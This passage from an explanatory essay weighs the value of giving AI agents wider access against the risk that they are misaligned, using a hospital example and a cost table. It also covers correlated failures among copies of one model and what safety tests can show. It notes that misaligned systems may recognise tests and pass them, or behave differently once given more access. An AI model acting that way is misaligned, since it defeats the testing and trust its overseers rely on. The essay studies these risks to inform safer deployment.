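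Greater reach can outweigh such a loss. In another example, Bob and Alice have the same values and information, but Alice can reach three boxes and Bob can reach five. The average payoff is 0.67 for Alice and 1.90 for Bob, so she should delegate even if he charges a fee of 1. But greater reach can also lower the payoff. If Bob could reach a sixth box and would open it at a loss of 10, his average would fall to about −0.1.

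Herrmann and colleagues prove that trusting an agent with every possible decision makes sense only if its values and beliefs are almost perfectly aligned with the principal's. Trusting it with a particular kind of decision can make sense with much less alignment. For instance, suppose a misaligned agent would cost the hospital from the first example $0.1 million if limited to appointments, $3 million if it could read patient records, and $10 million if it could also change them. The table subtracts the expected cost from the original net values, in millions of dollars.

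| Access for the agent | Net value, 0.55% risk | Net value, 9.1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments only | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Reading patient records | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Reading and changing records, orders and bills | 0.24 | −0.61 |

The hospital should let the agent read records if the test is reliable. If the test is unreliable, the hospital can still use the agent but should limit it to appointments.

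The hospital could also start by letting the agent handle appointments, then widen its access as it proves reliable. Herrmann and colleagues simulate this kind of learning and find that it tends towards the best choice, but they warn that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. Their simulations assume that the agent follows a fixed policy. If an agent behaved differently once it had more access, its early record would be a poor guide to its later behavior.

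### Copies that fail together

If 100 hospitals use copies of one model, their failures are not independent. In Anthropic's investigation, all four runs of Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for their target. Suppose each hospital's agent has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. On average, one hospital a year has a failure, whether the agents fail independently or all at once. But the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in a million if they fail independently, and 1% if they all fail together.

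Whether failures happen simultaneously matters when damage grows faster than the number of failures. Suppose the first ten failures each cause a loss of 1, because other hospitals can take the patients, and each further failure causes a loss of 10. The expected yearly loss is about 1 if failures are independent and 9.1 if they are simultaneous. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) therefore focuses less on each model's own error rate and more on the chance that all the models fail together.

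Diversity among AI systems protects society against losses that require many failures, but it can increase the risk of extinction when a single failure is enough to cause it. If any one of 100 different systems could kill everyone, and each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the total risk would be about 63%. With 100 copies that either all fail or all behave, it would be 1%.

Buying AI models from several companies may not provide much diversity. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Taking a majority vote among five models' solutions improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors had been independent. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), models from different providers also pick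 the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts.

Two studies suggest that models become more correlated as they become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more similar errors among larger models and among models from the same company. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. The studies differ on how much the company matters. The size of the problem is less certain. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that it depends on what counts as independence, since two models may miss the same question because they share a flaw or just because the question is hard.

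### When an average risk is enough

For a one-time gamble like Jones's, a planner using a simple model can account for the chance that a system recognises the test by raising the average risk from 0.55% to 9.1% and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This assumes that the system is finished and already tested, and that its access and number of copies are fixed.

The reply fails when the planner still has choices that affect the risk. Both versions of the earlier example have an average risk of 10% before the test, and a planner who knew only that would refuse to deploy the system in either. But if 5% of misaligned systems pass, testing lets society deploy safely about 90% of the time. If 90% pass, no test result can justify deployment, so the test is worthless. The planner therefore needs to know how misaligned systems respond to the test to decide whether to run it. Choosing how much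 access to grant, or whether to retrain systems that fail, also requires knowing how the risk would change.

Developers also have to estimate the average. If a developer sees no harm in 1,000 independent test runs, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, but only for situations that the system treats like those tests.
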